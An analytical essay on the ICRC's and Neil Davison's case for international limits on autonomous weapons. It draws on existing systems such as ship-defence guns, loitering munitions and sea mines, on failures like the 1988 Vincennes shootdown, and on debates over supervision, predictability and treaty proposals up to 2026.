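# Neil Davison and the Red Cross on what existing autonomous weapons show about human control

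## Why the argument starts from weapons already in use

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some that defend ships against incoming missiles have been in service since the 1980s. Since 2014, states have discussed how to deal with autonomous weapons in general under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organisation that works to protect the victims of armed conflict, wants those talks to produce agreed international limits. It bases much of its case for the limits that future weapons will need on how armed forces keep control of the autonomous weapons they already own.

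Neil Davison has helped to make that case in public, first as scientific and policy adviser in the Arms Unit of the ICRC's Legal Division and later as a senior adviser in its Department of International Law and Policy. By 2021, when he was interviewed for *Stay In Command*, a podcast series from the Australian disarmament group SafeGround, he had worked on weapons for almost 20 years, nine of them at the ICRC. He wrote one of the main texts and co-wrote another. The first is the legal chapter in a volume of expert perspectives from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), published in the month when a formal group of government experts first met on the subject. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Peldán Carlsson and colleagues, 2020), which he wrote with three researchers from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives only the four authors' views.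 The ICRC's position papers are the organisation's own rather than Davison's, but his 2017 chapter openly draws on them and repeats some of their sentences almost word for word.

### A definition about what people do

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions". The two critical functions are selecting a target, which includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it, and attacking the target, which means using force to neutralise, damage or destroy it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the ICRC's report of an expert meeting held that year, explains that the definition depends on the role of the human, not on the machine's "degree of autonomy".

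In practice, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it selects a target and fires without a person making those decisions. This is true whether it runs on machine-learning software or on a radar and a fire-control computer from the 1980s. A drone that flies itself but waits for a remote operator to choose the target and fire is not autonomous in this sense.

### The rules, and who has to keep them

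The legal part of the argument comes from international humanitarian law, which limits how parties fight an armed conflict and protects people who take no part in it. Three of its rules matter most here:

- *Distinction* obliges attackers to tell military objectives from civilian objects, and active combatants from civilians and from fighters who are wounded or surrendering.
- *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian casualties and damage to expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
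- *Precautions in attack* oblige attackers, among other things, to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be disproportionate.

In the UNODA chapter, Davison starts from the premise that these rules bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack. A weapon has no legal duties, and its user cannot transfer the duties, or accountability for breaking them, to a machine. He therefore argues that the design and use of weapons must allow commanders and operators to make the necessary judgements. His example of a weapon that may fail this requirement is a mobile one that searches a wide area for a long time without supervision or a communication link. The commander who authorised the launch will not know exactly where or when an attack will take place, and so may be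 unable to weigh the harm to civilians or react if circumstances change.

In the SafeGround interview, Davison described the use of autonomous weapons as a shift from specific to generalised decisions. The user of an ordinary weapon chooses a particular target at a particular time and place, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon activates it, and what its sensors detect then determines what it strikes, when and where. The user therefore has to make the legal judgement earlier, when they know less.

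Davison says people can exercise control over an autonomous weapon at three stages: in development, through design, testing and instructions for use; at activation, through the decision to use the weapon at a particular time and place; and during operation, by watching the weapon and stopping it. The ICRC's April 2016 position paper, *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, leaves open whether control at the first two stages can make up for little or no control at the last. Existing weapons are the obvious place to look for an answer because armed forces have used them for decades.

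### The 2016 expert meeting

The ICRC brought together representatives of 20 states and 14 individual experts in robotics, law, policy and ethics at Versoix, Switzerland, on 15 and 16 March 2016. The meeting's stated purpose was to learn from experience with existing weapons where the limits on autonomy should lie, and what kind and degree of human control the law and ethics require. China, India, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all took part, so the participants included countries that build these weapons. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

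Davison and Gilles Giacca, an ICRC legal adviser, drafted the background paper, which does not necessarily state the organisation's positions. It sorts existing weapons with some autonomy in their critical functions into five classes:

- missile- and rocket-defence weapons, such as the Phalanx ship-defence gun;
- active protection systems, which detect and destroy rockets or missiles heading for an armoured vehicle;
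- anti-personnel "sentry" guns, for guarding borders and perimeters;
- sensor-fuzed munitions, which find a target with their own sensors in the area where somebody fires them, along with certain missiles and loitering munitions, which can wait over an area before they strike;
- torpedoes, and sea mines that launch a torpedo when they detect a ship or submarine.

The paper's descriptions of individual weapons come from limited public sources, many of them manufacturers' web pages. These sources are enough to show that such weapons exist and roughly how they work, but they are weaker support for claims about how crews use them in combat.

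The participants left unclear whether, in law, the "attack" happens when a person activates the weapon or only when the weapon uses force against a target. If activation is the attack, a commander might make one assessment of proportionality to cover everything that follows. If each use of force is an attack, the commander is accountable for strikes whose time and place nobody knew in advance. The distinction matters more when a weapon can make many strikes after one activation.

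### The argument in five premises

Neither Davison nor the ICRC numbers the steps, but the reasoning goes like this:

1. Some weapons in service already select and attack targets on their own.
2. Armed forces use most of them under tight constraints.
3. The constraints keep the weapons' effects predictable enough for the user to judge an attack lawful.
4. Loosening the constraints removes that predictability.
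5. So states should turn such constraints into internationally agreed limits.

The first four condense a more carefully worded passage of the ICRC's April 2016 paper. The ICRC wrote there that existing weapons offer "a certain degree of predictability", which "may be lost" as tasks become more complex or environments more dynamic. Davison ended his 2017 chapter with the fifth, urging states to begin determining where the limits must lie.

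In the UNODA chapter, Davison defines predictability as knowledge of how a weapon will function in any given circumstances of use, and of the effects that will result. Reliability is knowledge of how consistently the weapon will function as intended, without failures or unintended effects. A weapon can be reliable without being predictable. For example, a munition that homes in on radar signals may work flawlessly every time, even though its user cannot say which radar it will hit. Better engineering improves reliability, but the user still does not know what will be in the area when the weapon gets there.

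Different classes of weapon support different premises. Missile-defence guns and active protection systems are the best evidence for the first three, because they fire without a further human decision, at one narrow type of target, in conditions their users largely know beforehand. Sensor-fuzed munitions and homing missiles also bear on the second and third premises, but their main constraint is the area at which somebody aims them. Loitering munitions and torpedo-launching mines are the weapons to examine for premise 4, since they search widely or wait for long periods. They are also why premise 2 covers only "most" weapons. Landmines, which were not among the five classes, bear on premise 4 because they wait for a victim, and on premise 5 because states have already agreed to ban the anti-personnel kind.

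Sentry guns are weak evidence about autonomous attacks on people. The ones in use apparently select human targets but leave the decision to fire to a remote operator, although some reports suggest that certain models could also fire without an operator's decision. Nearly every other weapon on the 2016 list attacks objects, so existing weapons provide little evidence about autonomous attacks on people.

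Premise 3 is weaker than it looks, and Davison himself has put it differently. In the 2021 SafeGround interview he argued that the consequences of using any autonomous weapon are always unpredictable to a degree, because the user does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. On this account, users of today's defensive systems make sure that no civilians or civilian objects are in the area, so that the unpredictability does not matter. This lesson is narrower than the one in the 2016 paper. If constraints make a weapon predictable, one could hope to find a suitable set for many settings, perhaps even a town. But constraints that work by keeping civilians away would not work where civilians live, and Davison expects much of the future use to be in such places.

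The argument also has a gap between premises 3 and 5. Existing weapons can show that a tight set of constraints is sufficient for lawful use, but not that each constraint is necessary, because armed forces may have adopted some of them for reasons unrelated to the law, such as the limits of the sensors or a commander's wish not to shoot down friendly aircraft. Premise 4 has to fill this gap, and in 2016 its support was mostly reasoning about weapons that did not yet exist: systems that move through varied surroundings, adapt their behaviour or operate in swarms. That reasoning is plausible, but it lacks the kind of operational record that supports the first two premises.

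Premise 5 remains an aim. In August, the ICRC (2026) issued a working paper on what a legally binding instrument should contain. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a UN conference in November ended without a mandate for a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it.

### Is the definition too broad?

Some participants at Versoix objected to the starting point. They thought a definition that includes weapons states already regard as lawful was too broad to regulate with, and one argued that states would need a narrower one before they could agree on rules. The worry is reasonable, because a navy has little reason to welcome a treaty that puts its missile defences in the same category as a robot that hunts people.

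Others separate "highly automated" weapons from "autonomous" ones. One speaker said that an automated weapon follows pre-defined rules to a predictable outcome, while an autonomous one chooses between courses of action, so its overall operation is predictable but its individual actions may not be. This is the more serious objection for the ICRC because, if ship-defence guns are merely automated, it is unclear what anyone could learn about autonomous weapons from decades of experience with them.

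The ICRC replied at the meeting that its definition was meant to bring the full range of weapons into the discussion, including those that raise no legal problem, so that participants could ask what makes them acceptable. It was not proposing the definition as a basis for prohibition. It said every weapon in the range raises the same questions: whether it can select and attack targets lawfully, whether somebody can be held to account if it does not, and whether it is ethically acceptable for a weapon to do this at all. All three speakers in the opening session supported the ICRC on the technical side, agreeing that no clear line divides automated from autonomous weapons. Another participant remarked that "fully autonomous" weapons might never exist, in which case a treaty limited to them would not apply to any weapon.

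This reply justifies the ICRC's choice of what to study. The person who activates a 1980s ship-defence gun does not choose the individual target, and neither would the user of a far more sophisticated weapon, so both raise the same kind of legal difficulty. The critics' distinction is about predictability, which the ICRC also cares about but prefers to assess after defining the category, while the critics make it part of the definition. The reply is less complete as a basis for drafting a treaty, because states would still have to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones within a broad category. The ICRC accepted this in April 2016. It thought that states could either define the problematic weapons or work out what human control requires, that both approaches might lead to the same result, and that the second looked more promising.

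The main alternative is American. No agreed definition exists in international forums, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, but the Pentagon has had its own since November 2012, in Directive 3000.09. The original wording, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced at the time, covers any weapon that can pick out and engage targets after activation with no more input from an operator. That is very nearly the ICRC's definition. The difference lies in the categories around it, which the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version in force since January 2023, keeps in updated form:

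| Category in the directive | What the operator does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and engages targets | A loitering munition that finds its own targets |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can also step in and stop an engagement | A ship-defence gun under supervision |
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual targets or target groups to engage | A homing missile fired at a chosen target |

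The Pentagon requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it generally exempts semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against incoming fire. This answers the complaint about breadth fairly well, since familiar weapons go through the ordinary process and the extra scrutiny falls on the rest. It works less well for munitions that a crew fires at an area or a group of vehicles. The Pentagon can count such a weapon as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group, while the ICRC counts it as autonomous because its sensors determine which vehicle it hits. People also routinely mix up the labels, as Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

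The two sides are closer on substance than their vocabulary suggests. In a June 2026 letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) describes the directive's procedures as ensuring that weapons function as intended, operate within geographical limits and allow for termination. These are constraints of the kind in premise 2. The two sides disagree over premise 5, which concerns whether such constraints should bind states internationally or remain national policy. National policy can change quickly. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to have come out.

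## Air and missile defence: autonomy under supervision

The best evidence that armed forces can keep an autonomous weapon under control comes from the guns and missiles that shoot down incoming missiles. At least 89 militaries have air defence systems, according to the international relations scholars Bode and Watts (2021) in *Meaning-less Human Control*. Many of these systems have an automatic mode, in which the weapon picks its targets and fires while a person watches. Much of the argument depends on whether that person can stop a bad shot.

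### How an engagement runs

Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun in service since 1980, is a typical close-in weapon system, a ship's last line of defence against missiles and aircraft. In automatic mode, an engagement by a weapon of this kind goes roughly like this:

1. The crew activates the weapon. Settings that people chose beforehand determine what it will treat as a target.
2. The radar detects an object, and the computer works out its speed and path.
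3. The computer checks the path against the zones in which the weapon may fire. Some systems also check for a signal that identifies friendly aircraft. If there are several threats, the computer ranks them by pre-programmed criteria.
4. The weapon aims at the point where the computer expects to hit the target, and fires.
5. The operator watches throughout and can call off the attack or switch the weapon off.

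In manual mode the operator authorises the shot, so whether the gun is autonomous depends on how the crew has set it. This makes official assurances hard to interpret. Bode and Watts quote a 2014 parliamentary answer in which Lord Astor of Hever said a human must authorise weapons release even with Phalanx, but they also cite British military doctrine on how the gun destroys incoming rockets in automatic mode. Either British crews fire it manually, or Lord Astor was counting the decision to switch it on as authorisation for whatever it then shoots at.

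Bode and Watts found reported response times of around six seconds from detection to engagement for several close-in weapons, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers about two kilometres in that time.

### From ships to bases, cities and tanks

The United States developed a land-based version of Phalanx, the Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM), after its forces in Iraq identified a need for one in 2004. Such a system is harder to use safely on land than on the open sea, because airliners may be overhead and bullets that miss could hit people on the ground. C-RAM's computer therefore uses constant updates on civilian and friendly flights to calculate where the gun may fire, and rounds that miss self-destruct. Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told the ICRC's March 2016 meeting that the system had shot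 down missiles and mortar rounds in hundreds of attacks since 2005. A speaker in the same session said there had been no reports of collateral damage in 11 years.

Israel's Iron Dome fires interceptor missiles instead of bullets, and only at threats that its configuration ranks as high priority. Ajey Lele, a retired group captain at an Indian defence institute, put its success rate at almost 90%, but added that it had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for potential threats. These mistakes matter more to the question of control than the success rate, which measures how well Iron Dome stops rockets, but the published record of the meeting includes no count of them.

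Trophy, also Israeli, is an active protection system for tanks and other armoured vehicles. Its radar detects an incoming grenade or missile, and its computer calculates whether the projectile would hit the vehicle. If so, the system fires a burst of small metal balls. Crews normally leave it on for a whole journey. The speaker, from an Israeli security institute, said there were no reports of civilian casualties from Trophy, which had then been in operational use for five years.

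These records are encouraging, but they date from 2016, and "none reported" does not mean there were none. The people who presented C-RAM and Trophy also came from the countries that developed them. More evidence would help most for Trophy, because it moves with the tank and nobody can clear its surroundings in advance.

Hall also warned his audience against drawing broader principles from C-RAM. A function that matters for protecting a base from mortar fire, he said, need not matter for another weapon with some autonomy. This directly contradicts the ICRC's method, which is to generalise from such cases. His point is fair for particular features, such as rounds that destroy themselves. It is less convincing for the purpose behind them, because users of other weapons also need some way of knowing or controlling who else the weapon might hit.

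Operators of sentry guns have more time to decide. Israel's Sentry Tech, a gun mounted on a pillbox, detects people with its sensors, but operators in a distant control station decide whether to fire. A participant at the meeting said the same of South Korea's sentry guns, although Davison and Giacca's background paper described the Korean aEgis guns as able to attack with or without an operator's decision. They also noted that removing the human from such weapons might take only a software upgrade, so armies are keeping the human there by choice. Armies have given up individual decisions that a person would be too slow to make, but have apparently kept them where the target is a human being and there is time to look.

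### Davison's three stages

In the UNODA chapter, Davison uses these defensive weapons to illustrate his three stages of control.

At the *development* stage, Davison's example is an active protection system. Its developers have to test it against the circumstances in which crews will use it, and set limits so that crews activate it only where its effects will be predictable. They also have to build in ways to supervise it and turn it off.

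A commander may activate the weapon against a specific attack or against a general threat over some period, such as rocket fire at a base. In both cases, the commander needs to know how the weapon will behave in the area and what else is there, above all whether there are civilians.

Davison notes that operators of some counter-rocket systems can still check an incoming projectile on a screen and cancel the interception during the *operation* stage.

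Davison argues that if testing and operational limits are not enough to keep an attack lawful, people must keep the ability to make decisions in the last stage, while the weapon is running. This leaves the operator with the hardest cases, because the power to veto an attack matters most where the surroundings are too varied for limits fixed in advance, and operators also take longest there to work out what is on the screen.

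### What went wrong in 1988 and 2003

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was skirmishing with Iranian gunboats at the time. It carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks ships and aircraft and controls the weapons used against them. Bode and Watts reconstruct the event from the Pentagon's inquiry and later accounts.

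The inquiry found that Aegis had performed as designed. It correctly displayed the airliner as climbing. It could not distinguish types of aircraft, and its designers had left that to human judgement. Later accounts, however, report that Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number without the captain's knowledge, and that the old number went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier.

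The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending. A senior officer could have checked this on the display but did not. The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings, probably because its pilot was not listening on those channels, and the crew read the silence as hostile. The captain decided to fire four minutes after the aircraft first appeared on radar. A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had the same radar data but no Aegis. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

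Since a person chose the target and ordered the launch, this was not an autonomous attack in the ICRC's sense. It still gives reason to doubt how well people work as the safeguard. The captain had forty times the six seconds that a close-in engagement allows, and his own ship's displays showed the correct altitude trend.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues classify the case as "under-trust", meaning that operators rely too little on the information a system gives them. Bode and Watts think the deciding factor was how people and machine worked together. The changed track number supports their view, because it gave the crew a reason for confusion unrelated to trust. The Navy's response also supports it, as it included a seven-year research project and a redesign of the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error.

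The other case is Patriot, an American missile-defence system that can run in automatic mode. It hit friendly aircraft twice during the 2003 Iraq war. A speaker at the ICRC meeting cited two such incidents in 13 engagements. Boulanin and colleagues blame what engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem, in which an operator who has had nothing to do for hours cannot grasp the situation quickly enough when something goes wrong. They draw on John Hawley, a specialist at the US Army Research Laboratory, who recalled that the Patriots' commander had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

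This is weaker evidence than the Pentagon's findings on the *Vincennes*, because there were only thirteen engagements and the explanation relies on one specialist's account rather than an accident inquiry. But it bears more directly on supervision. The *Vincennes* crew was busy throughout, while the Patriot crews were waiting, as supervisors of an automated weapon mostly do.

### Is the operator's control only nominal?

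Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and studied several cases in which such systems brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. They accept that militaries use these weapons within controlled settings and environments, but they think the operator's control is often "meaningless" in two senses. First, the systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate about a target. Second, each upgrade has moved a few more tasks to the machine, so human control means less than it used to.

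Bode and Watts also worry about the precedent these weapons set. They argue that as more states bought them, militaries came to accept a passive supervisor as normal without anyone openly deciding that this was enough. Diplomats now negotiating a standard of "meaningful human control" may find that military practice has already set a lower one. Bode and Watts want the law to require more of operators in specific targeting decisions than the ability to abort. Operators should also understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the system's choices instead of trusting them.

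The catalogue acknowledges its limits. It draws on manufacturers' marketing, press reports and other open sources, and describes its entries as indicative rather than definite. Rules of engagement are mostly secret, so a system may have an automatic mode that its crews seldom use. The accidents were chosen because something had gone wrong, so they show how supervision fails but not how often. The argument about time holds despite these limits, because if six seconds is even roughly right, nobody is weighing up the individual target.

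Boulanin and colleagues concede much of this in their section on operational lessons. They write that people are by default bad supervisors of autonomous systems, because human attention is inconsistent and automation reduces awareness of the situation. People watch a system less closely the more reliable it seems, so a clean record like C-RAM's may make operators less alert. They conclude that supervision is "not a panacea" and in most situations cannot be the only safeguard.

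Among the remedies they discuss is a staffing rule by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

N(humans) = N(vehicles) + N(payloads) + 1

The formula includes a safety officer, so one vehicle carrying one weapon would need three people. This addresses overload, since one operator cannot watch the weapon, the target and the surroundings at once, but adding people does not extend the six seconds they have. Boulanin and colleagues also recommend continuous training and automatic fail-safes. Because people pay more attention when they are actively involved, they suggest that it may be better to keep targeting under direct human control wherever possible, except in cases such as missile defence, where people react too slowly.

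For that exception, human control has to come mainly from other limits. Alan Schuller of the US Naval War College argued for this at the ICRC meeting, saying that the law requires a person to be able to reasonably predict that the weapon will comply, but does not require a human decision close in time to the attack. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes autonomous weapons, took a similar position in 2020. Bode and Watts report, with some disapproval, that it judged Phalanx and Iron Dome to seem to stay within meaningful human control because they operate within tight parameters, fire at munitions rather than people and allow a human override.

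At the American presentation of C-RAM, participants asked whether the speed of such systems left a person enough time to intervene. A speaker replied that C-RAM operated only for limited periods. This did not answer the question, but a limit on operating time does not depend on a person reacting quickly.

This reply is convincing for a ship's gun firing at missiles over an empty sea. The important human decision there is when to switch the weapon to automatic and for how long, and a commander can take minutes or hours to make it. The reply is much less convincing where civilian aircraft share the sky. Aegis had a long-range radar meant to give its crew time to judge, but the *Vincennes* was operating so close to an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft that the crew lost most of this time. In such a place, limits set in advance no longer rule out a terrible mistake, so preventing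 one depends on the operator.

The ICRC and Davison's group have been inconsistent about how many existing autonomous weapons are supervised. In 2016 Davison and Giacca wrote that "some" were under real-time supervision. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues wrote that all of them were. That cannot be right, because they say on the same page that supervising a landmine is impossible. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the ICRC wrote "almost all", and also acknowledged that present restrictions are "not uniformly effective" in addressing the humanitarian, ethical and legal concerns.

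The wording of a supervision requirement would therefore matter a lot. If states required only supervision, a navy could comply by giving operators a veto they had no time to use. Bode and Watts's three conditions are stricter. If they applied to every shot, no crew could meet them against a missile six seconds away, and the ship would have to give up its automatic defences. If they applied to the decision to switch the weapon to automatic and keep it there, they would still be demanding, but a trained crew could meet them.

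## Limits on target, time, area and surroundings

Operators with six seconds to react depend on limits that somebody set earlier. In the UNODA chapter, Davison lists seven "operational parameters" of this kind. Developers set most of them, and commanders set or adjust some when they activate the weapon:

- the weapon's task
- the type of target it may attack
- the force and munitions it uses, and their effects
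- the environment in which it operates
- its mobility
- the time frame of its operation
- the level of human supervision, and people's ability to intervene after activation.

In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues, Davison among them, sorted such measures into three types of control and argued that users need a combination of them:

| Type of control | Typical measures | Davison's parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
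| On the weapon's parameters of use | Restrict targets and tasks, limit time and area, constrain effects, build in a fail-safe | Task, target, force, mobility, time frame |
| On the environment | Use the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keep them out | Environment |
| Through human–machine interaction | Supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary | Supervision |

The types overlap. The report's summary lists limits on time and area among the weapon's parameters, while its legal chapter treats them as a way to control the environment. Both make sense, because a commander who knows a weapon will run for ten minutes over one valley can learn a lot about who is there.

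### What each limit tells the user

The 2016 meeting left unclear whether the legal "attack" happens at activation or at each strike. In its December 2025 paper, the ICRC said that each time the weapon selects and strikes a target is a separate attack, and that all of these attacks begin at activation. Lawyers disagree about this. On the ICRC's reading, the user has to judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time until the weapon shuts down. The user can do this only if the range of possible strikes is small.

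Limiting the type of target narrows what the weapon will hit. The weapon fires when its sensor data match a target profile, a generalised pattern such as a shape or a radar signature. In law, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A military radar, a tank or a warship is military by nature. A truck or a building is usually military only by its use, which can change after launch. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike, a change the weapon's sensors would not detect.

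A narrow target profile is therefore not enough. An engineer could write one for a single model of pickup, and the user still would not know who was driving it. Problems can remain even when the target is military by nature. An abandoned tank would still match its profile, but destroying it may gain nothing, and a radar may stand next to a block of flats.

Limiting how long a weapon operates reduces the chance that the situation will change between activation and strike. A scout's report that a road is empty may still be true after two minutes, but probably not after six hours. If the area is also limited, the user knows where a strike could fall and which places to check beforehand.

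Controlling the surroundings is meant to protect people other than the target. Armed forces can pick a place without civilians or, as the ICRC (2021) describes, use barriers, warning signs and exclusion zones to keep them out. This also protects civilians if the other limits fail, because a weapon that mistakes its target in an empty area has no civilians to hit.

### An illustration: two loitering munitions

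The ICRC's report of the 2016 meeting gives figures for two loitering munitions, the Hero 30 and the larger TARES. A person chose the targets for both at the time, but the speaker named them as the type of weapon that could become autonomous. A rough calculation that treats each weapon's range as the radius of a circle around the launch point illustrates how quickly the possibilities multiply.

| | Hero 30 | TARES | Ratio |
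| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range | 40 km | 200 km | 5 |
| Reachable area (π × range²) | about 5,000 km² | about 126,000 km² | 25 |
| Flight time | 0.5 hours | 4 hours | 8 |
| Area × time | about 2,500 km²-hours | about 503,000 km²-hours | 200 |

The last row gives the outer limits of where and when a strike could happen. The area searched would be far smaller, because a sensor covers only part of the ground at once and a munition that flies 200 km out has less time left to search.

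The limits a commander sets can matter more than what the hardware can do. For example, confining TARES to a circle of 10 km radius for half an hour would cut its product of area and time 3,200-fold, to about 157 km²-hours, well below that of an unrestricted Hero 30.

### Three weapons that search

BONUS is a Swedish-French sensor-fuzed artillery shell. A gun crew fires it at a chosen place, where it releases two submunitions that scan the ground for armoured vehicles as they fall and fire downwards if they detect a match. The limits on target, time and area are all tight because the sensors search only for military vehicles, for a few seconds, in the patch of ground below. The limit on surroundings is loose because nothing in the shell detects or excludes civilians, and nobody can call it back. But the crew's information has had little time to go out of date, so their legal judgement is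 close to the one they would make for an ordinary shell.

The Israeli Harpy flies to an area and circles until its receiver picks up a hostile radar, then dives into the radar. Its target type is about as narrow as BONUS's, but its limits on time and area are much looser. It can stay in the air for hours, and which radar it hits depends on which one is transmitting. Its limits on surroundings are the weakest, because the signal identifies the radar but not the houses nearby, and a crew can drive a mobile radar into a village after the launch. A user can reduce the risk to people nearby by choosing a remote search area and a short flight.

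The American Mark 60 CAPTOR is a mine tethered to the seabed. It compares the sounds it detects with stored signatures of submarines and launches a torpedo when they match. Its target type is narrow and its position is fixed, but it may remain active for a very long time. A speaker at the 2016 meeting said that some mines of this general kind shut down after a set number of weeks, while others stay active as long as the battery lasts. Nobody can communicate with a CAPTOR after laying it, so the navy cannot update its signatures or switch it off if the war ends.

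The speaker cited the acoustic libraries as the protection for civilian ships, and said that states tell each other where the mines are. One participant thought autonomy might be easier at sea because there is less clutter than on land. Another replied that this was becoming less true, as more civilian vehicles work at sea for science and industry. Such traffic undermines the limit on surroundings, which a navy cannot restore once the mine is in place.

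Operators normally cannot stop these weapons once they are searching on their own. This is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's statement that people supervise almost all existing autonomous weapons. It also suggests that limits on time and area can partly make up for missing supervision, although the unsupervised period ranges from seconds for BONUS to perhaps months for CAPTOR.

### Predictability, and weapons that learn

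Davison argues that a user must be able to predict the weapon's technical performance, the environment and how the two interact. A stationary weapon with a single task, one type of target, a simple environment, a short operating time and a supervisor may be predictable enough for lawful use. The conclusion may be very different for an unsupervised weapon that has several tasks or adapts its behaviour, and searches a complex environment over a wide area or for a long time. Most real weapons fall between these two cases, and Davison does not say how much predictability lawful use requires.

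Software that keeps learning after activation causes a separate problem. If it changes what it treats as a target, the army is using a weapon that nobody has tested. Participants at the 2016 meeting heard about research on target-recognition software that would learn new targets in real time and add them to its library. One participant doubted that such a weapon could pass a legal review, since in principle every change would make it a new weapon and require a new review.

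One speaker suggested letting a machine learn in some functions while locking others. He warned that a ground robot with strict limits on its target but complete freedom over its route might drive through a village on the way. Its designers would have to limit the route as well.

The ICRC's 2025 paper goes further and lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" among those likely to be unpredictable. That category is broader than the testing argument supports, because engineers can train a recognition system, freeze it and test the frozen version, so that the army would use the same version that was tested. The system would still be opaque and might fail in scenes unlike those in the tests, which are good reasons to use it only in narrow conditions.

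### Does present practice justify the limits?

Critics can object that military practice shows what armies find convenient rather than what the law requires. The ICRC partly conceded this in 2021, when it wrote that existing limits help to avoid risks to "friendly forces" as well as civilians.

The ICRC argues that the law itself makes limits necessary, because it requires every possible strike to be judged in advance. The argument then needs existing practice only as evidence that armed forces can work within such limits, and practice does provide it. But neither the ICRC nor Boulanin and colleagues say how many hours or square kilometres the law allows. Boulanin and colleagues write that this depends on the weapon and its location, among other things. If a treaty limited "duration" without giving a figure, commanders would still have to work out what that meant.

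A clean record over an empty sea is also weak evidence of how a weapon would perform in a city. The ICRC agrees, and wants to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians. Boulanin and colleagues were less strict. They wrote that where civilians are concentrated, users would have to compensate for the lost predictability with measures such as limits on time and space and real-time supervision. That approach might permit some use in towns. Taken literally, the ICRC's rule would forbid it, even for a system like Trophy that fires at a rocket heading for a tank. Trophy's published record is too limited to settle the disagreement.

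Some experts at the 2019 workshop behind the Boulanin report thought that better sensors might eventually replace fixed limits, since the more sophisticated the weapon, the less control its user needs during an attack. The ICRC replied in 2021 that the right comparison is between people using ordinary weapons on targets they choose and people using autonomous weapons on targets they do not specifically choose. It concluded that autonomy makes attacks less precise.

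As a general rule, this is too strong. A battery that fires BONUS at a column of tanks will probably do less damage to the surroundings than one that covers the same ground with ordinary shells. But sensors mostly help identify what an object is, while the hard legal cases depend on what people are using it for. Opponents also jam and deceive sensors, so trials are an imperfect guide to how they will perform in war. Better sensors could justify a wider search for warships, but they give much less reason to relax the limits on attacking trucks or on attacks in crowded places.

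The ICRC (2019) pointed out that civilian standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars also set operational constraints and require supervision and reliability.

### Are the limits holding?

If armies keep autonomous weapons in simple settings because the technology works best there, they have a reason to use them in more complex settings once the technology improves. The objection about convenience therefore conflicts with the objection that a treaty may be unnecessary because armies already restrain themselves.

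The ICRC says this is starting to happen. In 2021 it expected future weapons to rely more on machine learning, attack people and more kinds of objects, cover wider areas for longer, and operate in towns with less supervision. In the 2025 paper it reported a trend towards looser constraints on where armed forces may use autonomous weapons and what they may attack with them. It also mentioned swarms and "offensive" weapons such as loitering munitions.

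The 2025 paper's warning is stronger than its evidence. It does not describe an attack in which an army abandoned the older limits. Much as in 2021, it reports that the weapons are used mostly against military targets and mostly with no civilians nearby, and that many are fixed in place. The ICRC no longer says that most of them run autonomously only for short periods, and it does not explain why it dropped this point. For the trends, the paper cites other people's work, including Ingvild Bode's 2023 study of loitering munitions and a 2021 report by United Nations experts on Libya. The paper calls them trends in "military interest and investment", which describes what armies want and fund more than how they fight.

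In the latest public warning, in August 2026, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president said that the risks had "intensified" and that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting people autonomously (Al-Monitor, 2026). The word "close" suggests that they did not think this had happened yet.

The ICRC (2026) also argues that common rules in a treaty would give developers clarity, spare them costly redesigns and promote shared standards across countries. It says the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons. These benefits would be a reason for a treaty even if no army had loosened its limits on these weapons, but they would be smaller if major military powers did not join.

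### The proposed limits, from 2021 to August 2026

In May 2021 the ICRC called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and for limits on the rest. The December 2025 paper kept this structure but used firmer language. It also called for a cap on the number of engagements, and for a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism where supervision is not feasible. In August 2026 the ICRC was responding to a draft report by the government experts, so it mainly said which parts to keep and what to add.

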